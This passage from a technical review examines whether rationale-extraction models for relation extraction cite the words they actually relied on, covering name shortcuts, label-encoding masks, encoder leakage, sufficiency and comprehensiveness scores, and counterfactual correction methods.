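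|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps relation words | −1 | −10 |
| Selector keeps names | −20 | −2 |

The best outcome is −1, but at −2 neither player can improve by switching alone. A selector that switches to relation words gets −10, and a predictor that switches gets −20.

The paper also proves that the shape of the loss makes such traps likely. Let π now stand for the probability that the selector keeps the relation words and not the names. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in π:

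π × (loss on relation words) + (1 − π) × (loss on names)

With the best predictor for each π, the loss is the lowest value on any of these lines at that π. The resulting curve is concave, so its local minima are at the ends, π = 0 and π = 1. Training that starts near "always names" can move to that end and stay there, even if "always relation words" has a lower loss.

The experiments on beer reviews show how strong the effect can be. In one, the predictor first trained on only the first sentence of each review, which is usually about the beer's look. Then the full model trained to predict the palate rating. After 10 rounds of initial training, the selector chose the first sentence in 64% of test reviews, and after 20 rounds it did so in all of them. Annotators had marked the first sentence as relevant to palate in only 0.2% of reviews.

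The other experiment is closer to the case of names. The researchers put a comma or a full stop at the start of each review, chosen so that it matched the rating in a fixed share of reviews. This clue was weaker than the relevant text but easier to learn:

| Share of reviews where the mark matches the rating | First sentence selected, aroma | First sentence selected, palate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12.6% | 24.3% |
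| 75% | 25.3% | 100% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 100% |

Prediction accuracy on palate stayed between 80% and 84% throughout, so a developer who watched only accuracy would hardly have noticed. Adding a second predictor that receives a softly weighted version of the full text reduced the share at the 80% setting to about 30% for both aspects.

Names may act like these punctuation marks, since both are easy to learn and less reliable than the relevant text, but this is an inference because the experiment involved no relations. A model could still select misleading words from a collection without name shortcuts. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found that the selector can itself create a false link between the words it keeps and the label, even if the two are unrelated in the original data.

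Brinner and Zarrieß avoid interlocking by training the classifier on full texts only, so it never adapts to masked ones. The same network also outputs a mask, and training adjusts the mask until the kept words alone produce the right label and the remaining words don't. The classifier can still learn the name shortcut from the full texts, though, and a mask that explains the classifier well will then consist of names.

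### Explaining a finished model that relies on names

Attribution methods can produce a names-only rationale without a selector or a length penalty. Suppose a trained model gives "founded by" a probability of 0.97 for the full SpaceX sentence, 0.90 without "was founded by" and 0.40 without the names. A deletion method then scores the names at 0.57 and the phrase at 0.07. A user who looks only at the top three words sees "SpaceX", "Elon" and "Musk", and misses that the model also used the phrase a little.

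Mask optimisation searches for the best mask directly. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) start from a trained classifier and one text. Their mask blends each word's vector with an uninformative padding vector, and the method adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

−ln p(label | kept part) + ln p(label | removed part) + length penalty + smoothness penalty

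The first term rewards keeping words that are enough for the model to predict the label. The second rewards removing only words from which the model can't recover the label, so it can add relation words to the rationale that the first term doesn't require. For example, if the model still predicts "founded by" from "was founded in 2002 by" with the names blanked out, the rationale has to include that phrase to satisfy the second term. But if the model depends on the names, it can't predict the label without them, and a rationale containing only the names satisfies both terms.

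The smoothness penalty makes neighbouring words share their weight. A word at distance d from word i receives a fraction exp(−d²/σᵢ) of word i's weight, and the penalty favours large values of σᵢ. With σᵢ = 4, "was" gets 78% of the weight of "SpaceX" and "founded" gets 37%. A relation word near a name can therefore enter the rationale because of its position, as can any other nearby word.

On film reviews, this method matched human rationales better than the attribution methods it was compared with. Leaving out the term for the removed part lowered the match, measured by token F1, from 0.47 to 0.40. Brinner and Zarrieß tested the method on reviews and images, not on relations. They also point out that the rationales will make no sense to people if the network doesn't reason as people do.

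Tan and Kok (2025), in *SMARTe*, build the explanation into a model that finds the entities and their relation together. It has a fixed number of slots, which are vectors that gather information from the words over several rounds of attention. Each slot then outputs one triple of subject, relation and object, or nothing, and the attention weights show which words it drew on. The loss for a triple has five terms:

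loss = relation error + errors for the first and last word of the subject + errors for the first and last word of the object

Four of the five terms reward finding the names, and none directly rewards attention to relation words. Relation words help only by reducing the relation error, and the model can often reduce that error without them because its news data are the NYT collection, whose labels come from a database.

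Tan and Kok's attention maps fit this. In a sentence about Weinstein and a film company, the slot attends to the two names and to "founders". Other maps for the same relation, between a person and a company, highlight words such as "coach", "chef" and "president". But for relations between places, such as one location containing another, attention falls mostly on the name of the object. Tan and Kok conclude that the model there recognises known facts instead of deriving the relation from the sentence. For relations with few training examples, the maps are incoherent even when the label is right. These maps are selected examples, and Tan and Kok do not count how often relation words appear.

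### Objectives that do reward relation words

A developer who wants relation words in the rationale can add a term for them to the training objective. Tang and Surdeanu did this with words from hand-written rules. Paranjape and colleagues used human marks on 25% of the training examples, and for those examples they replaced the bottleneck term with a penalty for missing a marked sentence. Agreement with human rationales (token F1, out of 100) rose from 42.7 to 63.9 on a fact-checking collection and from 24.9 to 54.0 on a reading-comprehension collection, but only from 27.5 to 28.2 on film reviews.

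Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Answer Lies Within*, managed without human marks. Their language model reads two sentences, writes an explanation and says whether both express the same relation. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers and, only when the answer is correct, explanations that contain suitable phrases. The phrases come from a dictionary for each relation, which a language model compiled from the original model's own correct answers. For each of the two sentences, the explanation earns

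(0.4 × entity phrases + 1.0 × relation phrases) / (number of words / 5)

and the reward is the average of the two. A 20-word explanation with two phrases of each kind scores 0.70, and one with only the two entity phrases scores 0.20. Relation words thus raise the reward directly, whether or not they improve the prediction.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-14B reached an F1 of 48.1 on a one-example version of NYT29, compared with 27.7 when the reward counted only correct answers. On TACRED the gain was much smaller, from 32.2 to 32.6. Human raters preferred the new explanations, which used words like "enroll" and "attend" for a school relation where the untrained model wrote "associated".

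These explanations, however, are generated text and do not limit what the predictor sees. The reward counts a phrase wherever the model writes it, and training does not check whether the answer depended on that phrase. A model could recognise SpaceX and Elon Musk, answer from memory and still earn the reward by writing "founded".

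## When the cited words are not what the model relied on

A model can mention "founded" in its explanation even when it took the answer from stored facts. The reverse also happens, when a model uses "was founded by" to choose the label but cites only the two names in its rationale. So the words in a rationale alone don't show whether the model uses the names as a shortcut.

### Four combinations

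| | The rationale cites only the names | The rationale cites relation words |
|---|---|---|
| The model relied on the names | Faithful; a reader can spot the name shortcut | Unfaithful; the model appears to have read the text |
| The model relied on the context | Unfaithful; the model appears to have guessed | Faithful, and plausible too |

When a model relies on a name shortcut, a rationale that cites only names is useful because it reveals the shortcut. Jacovi and Goldberg list three uses for highlighted words: disputing a decision, debugging a model, and deciding how far to trust its advice. If the model outputs "founded by" for the press-conference sentence and cites "Elon Musk, SpaceX", a user can object that it ignored the rest of the sentence, and a developer knows to fix the shortcut.

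If a model used the context but its rationale cites only the entity names, the developer will look for a shortcut that doesn't exist and may replace a good model with a worse one. But the odd-looking rationale also gives the developer a reason to test the model on other sentences with the same names, which would correct the mistake.

An explanation misleads readers most when the model relies on the names but cites relation words, because nobody has a reason to check. Someone who saw the correct label and the quoted phrase for the first SpaceX sentence would not expect the error on the second.

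Many models probably fall in between. In the earlier invented example, deleting the names lowered the probability of "founded by" by 0.57, and deleting the phrase lowered it by 0.07. A rationale that contains both includes the words that mattered, but it doesn't show that the names mattered about eight times as much.

Even a faithful names-only rationale can fail to warn a reader who already knows the fact and, like the annotators in the "Obama" example, supplies the missing relation from memory. The same reader would notice the gap at once if both names were unfamiliar. A pretrained model is also most likely to have stored the fact when the pair is famous. The reader and the model may then both be relying on memory, in which case the reader's agreement is not evidence that the text states the relation.

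Readers also differ in what they take highlighted words to mean. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two natural interpretations. Readers may see the words as a summary containing everything that informed the decision, or as evidence for a decision that the model may have made from the full text. They argue that a select-then-predict model guarantees neither interpretation if its selector was trained on the task, because the selector may already have chosen the answer when it picks the words.

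### Labels encoded in the choice of words

The select-then-predict design doesn't ensure that the selected words were responsible for the prediction, although Brinner and Zarrieß describe it as doing so, because the selector's choice of words can carry information of its own.

Suppose a selector learns to keep only the names when a text states that Musk founded SpaceX, and to add one more word when it doesn't:

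| Sentence | Words kept | Predictor's output |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX was founded in 2002 by Elon Musk | SpaceX Elon Musk | founded by |
| Elon Musk answers reporters' questions at a SpaceX press conference | Elon Musk at SpaceX | no relation |

Both outputs are correct, and the model as a whole relied on the context. But a user who sees the first rationale would conclude that the model relied on the entity names. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, one that carries information in a way its readers don't expect.

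Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem through conditional dependence. In terms of the example, it is present if these two probabilities differ:

P(label | the text contains the kept words)

P(label | the selector kept exactly these words)

In the invented later news, 20 of the 100 sentences that mention SpaceX and Musk state that he founded it, so the first probability for "founded by" is 0.20. If the selector keeps the bare names only in those 20 sentences, the second probability is 1. The names can't account for the difference because all 100 sentences contain them.

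A selector can do this with very few words. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show a model that recognises handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel. The selector recognises the digit and picks a pixel whose position encodes it for the predictor. They also prove that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels, the best solution under a length penalty keeps at most one feature. The penalty, meant to make rationales concise, therefore favours selections that encode the label.

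TACRED has 42 labels. If the predictor always receives the names, the selector could encode any label in a sentence with 41 context words by keeping one of them or none. If the selector may keep any combination, six context words are enough, because they allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. In the digit experiment, the predictor could see the selected pixel's position. If a model deletes dropped words completely, the predictor can't see where they were, but the number and identity of the remaining words can still encode the label.

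Jethani and colleagues prove a related result, that a selector can omit features that only determine which other features matter. In their medical example, a blood test determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. The selector can use the blood test to choose an image and then pass on only the image. Similarly, in "Lawyers deny that SpaceX was founded by Bill Gates", a selector could respond to "deny" by passing on only the names as a code for "no relation". The rationale would then omit the word that decided the answer.

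To see whether such information is present in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict three models' decisions from the mask alone. It received only the sequence of ones and zeros, without any words. One of the models was FRESH, from *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), which trains its selector and predictor separately. The scores, in percent, were:

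| Collection | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AG News | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | no result | 54.2 |
| Elec | 50.0 | 60.8 | no result | 58.4 |

In a second test, the classifier received only the length of the selected text and its counts of capital letters and punctuation marks. On AG News, it predicted 46.8% of the decisions made by Lei and colleagues' model, compared with 41.4% when it received the same counts for the full texts.

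These scores are well above chance in several cases but too low for the mask to explain the models' accuracy. A mask can also reveal the label for innocent reasons, for example if the verdict appears in a different place in critical reviews than in favourable ones. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the scores show only that the predictor could be using this information, not that it does. They also describe a variant in which a lack of evidence for any other label signals a default label. In relation extraction, "no relation" is an obvious default, and a bare pair of names would be a natural way to signal it.

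Holvoet (2025) gives stronger evidence in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, using a task in which models decide whether a document supports or refutes a claim. The claim is indispensable, since a BERT model that sees only the documents reaches 53% accuracy on the validation set, close to chance. Holvoet then trained Paranjape and colleagues' bottleneck model with an added penalty for selecting any word of the claim. The model reached 82% accuracy without selecting any claim words. An independent BERT model, trained on full texts, reached 49% from the same selected words.

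Some models learned to do this without the added penalty. The selector kept between 2% and 94% of the claim across training runs that differed only in their random starting values and the length of the rationale. Some runs that kept 2% to 4% still reached 85% to 86%.

Many of these rationales resemble names-only rationales. The models with the added penalty selected more nouns and numbers and rarely any verbs, and one rationale for a correct answer contained only "papua", "indonesia" and "guinea", repeated many times. Those place names can't have provided the label, which depended on the claim, even though the model seems to have guessed from them. Holvoet searched the rationales for the code and couldn't find it, so inspecting rationales is not a reliable way to detect such a code.

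Liu and colleagues give a hand-picked example in which the whole rationale for a favourable rating is a full stop. They also trained a predictor on a random 10% of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on these fragments, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58%. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so the experiment mainly shows how easily a predictor learns accidental patterns in its training data.

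Attribution methods can have the same problem. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) used attribution scores to mask inputs in small logic puzzles and retrained models on what was left. Integrated gradients and several other methods rarely encoded information in the mask on simple puzzles, but consistently did so on puzzles built around "exclusive or", where no single input determines the answer.

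The usual check is to give the selected words to a predictor that was never trained with the selector. Holvoet subtracts this predictor's accuracy from the original model's and calls the difference the degree of unfaithfulness, which is 0.82 − 0.49 = 0.33 for the model above. Jethani and colleagues train their independent predictor on randomly masked inputs so that it can handle partial text. Training it on the selector's own output would undermine the check, because the predictor could learn the selector's code.

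In relation extraction, this check can miss a code if the independent predictor also has a name shortcut. Such a predictor would output "founded by" for "SpaceX Elon Musk", as the original model does, so the difference would be close to zero. The check is more informative if entity types or unfamiliar names replace the famous ones.

### A selector that decides first and then picks agreeable words

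A selector can also mislead without a code. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a dominant selector, which chooses the answer for one reason and gives the predictor words that suggest another. They imagine a film review that reads: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it chooses "negative". It has also learned from human-marked rationales that people don't cite "Iran", so it gives the predictor "disappointed" instead. The predictor outputs "negative", and the mistake looks like a simple misreading of one word. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the answer.

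An equivalent example for SpaceX needs a text in which a suitable word describes something else, such as "Elon Musk, who founded the Boring Company, spoke at a SpaceX press conference". A selector with a name shortcut chooses "founded by" from the pair of names, then keeps "Elon Musk", "founded" and "SpaceX". The rationale reads as if the text stated that Musk founded SpaceX, which it doesn't. The independent predictor from the previous check would not detect this, since it would also output "founded by" for "Elon Musk founded SpaceX".

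*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows how to build such a model deliberately. An ordinary classifier first reads the full text and decides whether it is positive or negative. A selector then keeps the first word if the decision was positive and the first two if it was negative. A second classifier learns to recover the decision from this selection. The resulting model should be as accurate as the original classifier, but the selected words don't explain its decisions.

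To disguise what a classifier relies on, a selector can keep the three words in the text that best match the decision, measured by their distance from a list of typical positive or negative words. A single network can then learn to imitate both the original classifier and the selector, so the resulting model has the same two parts as any other select-then-predict model. For relation extraction, the list for "founded by" might contain "founded", "established" and "started". The original classifier could rely entirely on names, and the user would still see a relation word whenever the text contained one.

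This construction proves that the design permits misleading rationales, but not that ordinary training produces them. Zheng and colleagues studied a different question, whether people can understand what a selector does. They replaced single words in film reviews with synonyms and kept only cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale changed in 34% of these cases for one model and 23% for another. For the first model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one.

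Graduate students then saw ten of a model's decisions and were asked to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give about 40. The study is too small to rule out that the students understood the selector slightly, but it suggests that seeing a few examples is not enough to notice when a selector is going wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model first predicts from the full text. A selector then looks for words that support the prediction, and the model must give the same output for those words alone. Zheng and colleagues object that a model trained on full sentences may behave arbitrarily on fragments, and they prefer rationales that exist before the prediction. A model with a name shortcut also gives the same output for "SpaceX Elon Musk" and "SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk", so both rationales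 pass this test. Jacovi and Goldberg promise only that the selected words support the decision, not that they include everything behind it. If the model uses a name shortcut, the selector may well pick the more persuasive words.

### Context that leaks through the encoder

Both failures above involve a selector that passes on the wrong words. A model can also pass on the right number of words and still give its predictor the whole sentence. This happens when an encoder, the network that turns words into vectors, processes the text before the selector drops anything. The two possible orders are:

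select, then encode: predictor(encoder(mask applied to x))

encode, then select: predictor(mask applied to encoder(x))

The difference matters because encoders such as BERT mix information between words. In simplified form, each layer updates the vector hᵢ of word i by

new hᵢ = hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ

where the sum runs over all words j in the sentence, aᵢⱼ is the attention that word i gives to word j, and V is a learned matrix. If "SpaceX" gives much attention to "founded", its new vector contains information about "founded". A mask that later keeps only the vectors for "SpaceX", "Elon" and "Musk" doesn't remove this information.

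Baldini Soares, FitzGerald and colleagues (2019) show how much of the context these vectors can hold in *Matching the Blanks*, the paper that introduced MTB. They placed markers around the two entities, ran BERT over the full sentence and gave the relation classifier only the vectors of the two opening markers. The classifier scored an F1 of 70.1 on TACRED, while a smaller BERT given only the names scored 46.6 in Peng and colleagues' experiments. A classifier that used BERT's usual summary vector for the whole sentence scored 65.7 on the development set, where the two marker vectors again reached 70.1. Dropping every context word after encoding therefore does not lower the score, and it is one of the better designs for relation extraction.

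*Spying on your neighbors* (2020) tests more directly what one word's vector contains about the other words. It trains a small classifier, called a probe, to recover that information from the vector. For "The lawyer questioned the judge", a probe might be trained to identify the subject noun from the vector for "questioned". *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* points out that attention weights computed over such vectors reflect unknown interactions between all the words, so they can't show how important any single word is.

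Information about unselected words leaks to the predictor when it reuses vectors that the encoder computed from the full sentence. The selector and predictor can share an encoder without this leak. In *FR* (2022), both use the same encoder weights, but the encoder runs again on the selected text.

The check follows directly:

1. Run the model on the full text and record its output and the selected words.
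2. Build a new input from the selected words alone, plus the two entities if the predictor always receives them.
3. Run the encoder and the predictor on this input.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Suppose a model gives "founded by" a probability of 0.97 for the full SpaceX sentence and cites only the names. If the probability for the re-encoded names is 0.95, the names are enough and the rationale may well be faithful. If it falls to 0.30, the names' original vectors probably contained information from "was founded by", and the model used context that it didn't cite.

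A drop can also occur because an encoder trained on full sentences handles three bare words badly. Training it on fragments as well would reduce this problem. Another option is to keep the names selected and change only the unselected words, for example from "was founded in 2002 by" to "was sued in 2002 by". The encoder then processes a normal sentence, and if the output changes, the unselected words must have influenced it.

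A stable output is also not conclusive. If the model cites "SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk" but relies on the names, re-encoding these words won't change its answer, because the names are still there. The check can detect context the model used but didn't cite. Detecting a shortcut behind a plausible rationale requires later tests that remove or replace the names.

Models that encode only the selected text avoid the leak but lose context from the rest of the document. *Why do you think that?* (2020) describes a model that gains faithfulness by using only the selected sentences. It can't work out who "she" is if the name is in a sentence it has dropped. This is a serious problem in document-level relation extraction, where many relations depend on several sentences, and it gives developers a reason to encode the full text first.

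### Tang and Surdeanu's model

Tang and Surdeanu describe their relation extraction model as faithful by design, and it encodes the full sentence first. It works like this:

1. Entity types replace the two names, as in "PERSON was born in CITY".
2. SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, computes a vector for every word of the sentence.
3. A first classifier decides whether the sentence states any relation at all.
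4. The selector marks the context words that matter.
5. The relation classifier receives the average vector of the marked words, that of the subject and that of the object, and chooses the relation.

The hand-written rules match about 21% of the training sentences that state a relation, and the model first trains on these alone. It then creates its own targets for the rest. It keeps words that the selector scores above 0.8, drops those below 0.2 and tries every combination of keeping or dropping the words in between. The target is the combination that gives the correct relation the highest probability. In the paper's example, "born" scores 0.86 and "in" scores 0.25, so the candidates are "born" and "born in". If the model assigns the correct relation a probability of 0.8 with "born" and 0.5 with "born in", "born" becomes the target.

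The results on TACRED, as F1 out of 100, were:

| Model | Relations | Agreement with words in the rules | Agreement with words people marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 70.52 | 95.76 | 62.05 |
| Full model without the selector | 70.62 | – | – |
| SpanBERT alone | 70.07 | – | – |
| Lei and colleagues' selector, adapted | 69.14 | 8.51 | 8.30 |

The full model's lead over SpanBERT is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the explanations didn't reduce accuracy and probably didn't improve it. The model's explanations agree with human annotations much more than those of the best attribution method in the comparison, which scored 36.48. Tang and Surdeanu measured this agreement on 100 sentences that no rule matched, so the selector had learned more than to repeat the rules. They marked the words themselves, without seeing any model's explanations, and scored each method against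 whichever of the two annotators it matched better.

The selector adapted from Lei and colleagues, which had no rules to learn from, marked nearly every word. It found 79.53% of the words in the rules, but only 4.65% of the words it marked were in the rules. Tang and Surdeanu tuned it to predict relations accurately, which they say hurt its explanations. The leak may also have hurt them, because it makes the prediction depend less on which context words are chosen.

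Tang and Surdeanu did not test whether their explanations were faithful because, they argued, the relation classifier relies only on the marked words and the entities. The classifier receives only the vectors for those words and entities, but SpanBERT computes these vectors from the whole sentence. In Lei and colleagues' original design, the predictor had a separate encoder that received only the selected words. Tang and Surdeanu found that a single shared encoder worked better, and access to the dropped words could be one reason.

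The decision between "relation" and "no relation" can also depend on unmarked words. The first classifier makes it from the vector of a special token at the start of the input, the usual summary vector in BERT-type models. Tang and Surdeanu themselves criticise other methods for using this vector, because it combines information from all the words. In TACRED, where four out of five instances have no relation, this classifier decides most of the answers.

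They also state in their implementation details that on TACRED they feed this same summary vector to the final layer for relation classification, which contradicts the description of the architecture. The passage may refer only to the plain SpanBERT model used for comparison, but they don't specify which model they mean. If it applies to the full model, the marked words have no direct role in choosing the relation.

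One of the model errors reported in the paper looks like a leak. In the sentence, Benjamin Chertoff "was not a close relative of Michael Chertoff". The model output "other family", and its explanation contained only the two entities. If that explanation were faithful, the model would have chosen "other family" after seeing just PERSON and PERSON, which fit "spouse", "siblings" and "children" equally well. It seems more likely that the word "relative" had influenced the vectors. Explanations that were empty or contained only the entities made up 4% of the sampled cases on TACRED and 19% on CoNLL04, a smaller news collection.

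Removing the selector also made no difference to the relation score on TACRED, as expected if the classifier already had the context. But on CoNLL04, removing it lowered F1 from 79.46 to 76.58, so the selection does have some influence on the answer there. CoNLL04 sentences often state several relations, and marking the relevant words seems to help the model tell them apart.

The relation classifier sees entity types instead of names, so it can't use stored facts or remembered labels for a particular pair. A names-only explanation from this model is therefore poor evidence of a name shortcut and more likely means that the model used context it didn't cite. When the explanation does contain relation words, they are usually sensible, but the selector learned from rules to mark such words and would do so whether or not the classifier needed them. Re-encoding only the cited words would help to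 distinguish these cases. For the Chinese government department, the new input would be "ORGANIZATION of the ORGANIZATION", and a faithful model should still output the subsidiary relation. For the Chertoffs, it would be "PERSON PERSON", and "other family" should disappear if it came from the dropped words.

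## Tests that remove the context or the names

Running a model again on only the words it cited shows whether it used context that it didn't cite. A tester can also check whether the context mattered at all by running the model on only the names, or only the context, and measuring how much the probability of its answer changes. The standard scores for rationales make two comparisons of this kind, but neither uses the names alone as a baseline.

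### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The two scores come from *ERASER*. Let p be the probability of the label that the model chose for the full text. Then

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

A low sufficiency score is good because the rationale alone gives nearly the same probability as the full text. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that removing the rationale lowers the model's confidence. A negative comprehensiveness score means that removing the rationale raises it. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate speech detection, uses both scores along with "soft" versions that weight words instead of deleting them.

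A names-only rationale can pass both tests. In the earlier invented example, a model gave "founded by" a probability of 0.97 for the full SpaceX sentence and 0.40 without the names. Suppose it gives 0.90 for the names alone, and wrongly outputs "founded by" for the press-conference sentence too:

| Probability of "founded by" | Founding sentence | Press-conference sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.97 | 0.92 |
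| Names alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Text without the names | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Sufficiency of the names | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Comprehensiveness of the names | 0.57 | 0.87 |

The names score better as an explanation on the second sentence, where the model's answer is wrong. The score is correct as a measure of faithfulness, because the model did rely on the names. But a developer who takes good scores as a sign of a good model would miss that the model is using the names as a shortcut.

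The sufficiency score of the names equals the comprehensiveness score of the context, because both subtract p(names alone) from p(full text). The values 0.07 and 0.02 therefore measure how much all the context words together contributed to the prediction. A good (low) sufficiency score for a names-only rationale is a warning that the context contributed little.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, reached a similar interpretation through experiments. They computed sufficiency for human-annotated rationales in six datasets, using four small language models. They expected low scores to indicate informative rationales and therefore correct predictions. Where they found a clear link, it was mostly the reverse, and the models tended to be right more often on the 10% of texts with the highest scores than on the 10% with the lowest. They concluded that the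 score captures the effect of the words outside the rationale, and renamed it "contextual impact". Part of this link is arithmetic, because their score starts from the probability of the correct label given the full text, which is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong. The new term still suits names-only rationales, because everything outside them is context.

The two scores can also disagree. Suppose another model can get "founded by" either from the names or from the phrase, and gives 0.97 for the full sentence:

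| Rationale | Rationale alone | Text without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Elon Musk | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| SpaceX, founded | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

Sufficiency favours the names, because they are enough by themselves. Comprehensiveness favours the second rationale, because removing one word from each source of evidence disables both. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur and argue that they don't make either score wrong. Sufficiency tests whether the cited words are enough for the prediction, and comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on them. The right comparison therefore depends on the claim being tested. In relation extraction, that claim is often that the model took the relation from the context,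 which neither score tests.

### Adding the cited context words to the names

Suppose that two models both output "founded by" and cite "SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk", with these invented probabilities:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| in 2002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| SpaceX Elon Musk | 0.96 | 0.30 |

Both rationales have a sufficiency of 0.00 and a comprehensiveness of 0.95, which are nearly perfect scores. But Model A hardly needs the phrase, while Model B depends on it. The last row shows the difference, and the standard scores leave it out. The missing comparison is

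gain = p(names + cited context words) − p(names alone)

which is 0.01 for Model A and 0.67 for Model B. It follows from splitting the effect of the whole context into two parts:

p(full text) − p(names alone) = gain + [p(full text) − p(names + cited context words)]

The term in square brackets is the rationale's ordinary sufficiency score. The gain is the part of the context's effect that the cited words account for, and sufficiency is the rest.

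If the gain and the whole effect are both near zero, the names were enough for the model's answer. If the gain is near zero but the whole effect is large, the model used context words that it didn't cite. A names-only rationale cites no context words, so its gain is always zero and only the whole effect can distinguish these two cases.

The closest precedent is a score for explanations written as free text. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, wanted to penalise explanations that merely combine the question and the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". They trained two evaluation models to predict the label. One received only such a restatement, and the other also received the explanation. The score is

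log p(label | restatement + explanation) − log p(label | restatement)

A positive score means the explanation adds information that supports the label, zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it doesn't support the label. On a set of commonsense questions, bare restatements scored quite high on two older metrics but low on this one.

In relation extraction, the two names could serve as the restatement. If the probability were 0.90 without the phrase and 0.97 with it, the score would be about 0.075 in natural logarithms, the same amount by which the three relation words reduced the prediction error in the earlier training example. But the score comes from evaluation models separate from the model under test, so it measures how much the words help predict the label, which may differ from how much the model under test used them.

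A gain near zero can occur without any fault in the model. If a dataset has no "no relation" label and only one relation fits the two entity types, the types determine the answer whatever the sentence says. This rarely applies in TACRED, because "no relation" is still possible even when only one relation fits the types. To check whether types explain a high probability from names alone, a tester can replace the names with their types, as in one of the five input formats of Peng and colleagues. If the probability stays high, the particular names added little.

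The gain may also be small because the probability from the names alone is already high. If it is 0.96, the context can add at most 0.04, even if the model uses context well and would change its answer for a sentence that contradicts the names. The press-conference sentence is a better test. If the probability of "no relation" rises from 0.10 with the names alone to 0.95 with the full text, the context has clearly outweighed the names.

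Another option is to keep the names in every input, just as Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, never erase the question or claim that comes with a document. Comprehensiveness then becomes

p(full text) − p(names + uncited context words)

This version always gives a names-only rationale a score of zero, because there is nothing to remove. It also shows that Model A relies on the names, assuming that "SpaceX in 2002 Elon Musk" gets the same 0.96 as the bare names. But it can underrate a model that uses the context if the text states the relation twice, because removing one statement leaves the other.

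### CoRE and the names-only prediction

Wang and colleagues used the names-only prediction to correct the answers of finished models. They call their method CoRE, short for "counterfactual analysis based relation extraction". It starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The graph has three nodes, the text X, the entities E and the predicted relation Y, and three arrows:

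X → E, X → Y, E → Y

The first arrow is there because the names come from the text. The text can therefore influence the answer directly or through the names, and an ordinary prediction doesn't show which route mattered. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues mask the text but leave the entities as they were. This gives three sets of scores, with one score per relation in each:

| Symbol | What the model receives | What the scores reflect |
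|---|---|---|
| Y_x | The full text | Context, names and general preferences |
| Y_names | The names, with the context masked | Names and general preferences |
| Y_empty | Neither the names nor the context | General preferences, such as for common labels |

They then measured how often IRE, a relation extraction model built on RoBERTa (a successor of BERT), still ranks its full-text answer highly without the context. Hit@k is the share of test items for which that answer is among the k highest-scoring relations in Y_names. When IRE's full-text answer was a person's title, employer or origin, Hit@1 was over 50% and Hit@k was over 80% for k ≥ 2.

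The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the two entities are a person and a job title, "title" and "no relation" are almost the only sensible labels, so "title" will nearly always be in the top two. The first figure is stronger evidence, because the answer stayed in first place for more than half of the items. But even for those items, the context alone may also have been enough. The figures also cover only three relations and leave out every item for which the model output "no relation".

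The corrected scores are

Y_final = Y_x − λ₁ Y_names − λ₂ Y_empty

Wang and colleagues chose the two weights on validation data, trying values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and used the same weights for all test items. A negative weight would add the names-only scores instead of subtracting them, so this tuning determined whether the method increased or reduced the influence of the names. Where entity types were available, the method also ruled out relations that didn't fit them. Neither step requires retraining the model.

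Invented scores for the press-conference sentence show how the correction works:

| | founded by | no relation |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Names only | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Empty input | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Corrected, with λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The context had raised the score of "no relation" from 0.5 to 3.0, but the names still outweighed it. The subtraction reverses the order here, but for the founding sentence it lowers the full-text scores from 8.0 and 1.0 to 5.1 and 0.2, so "founded by" still ranks first.

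The correction can only reveal an influence of the context that is already in the full-text scores. If a model ignores the context, Y_x equals Y_names for both sentences, so their corrected scores are the same whatever the weights.

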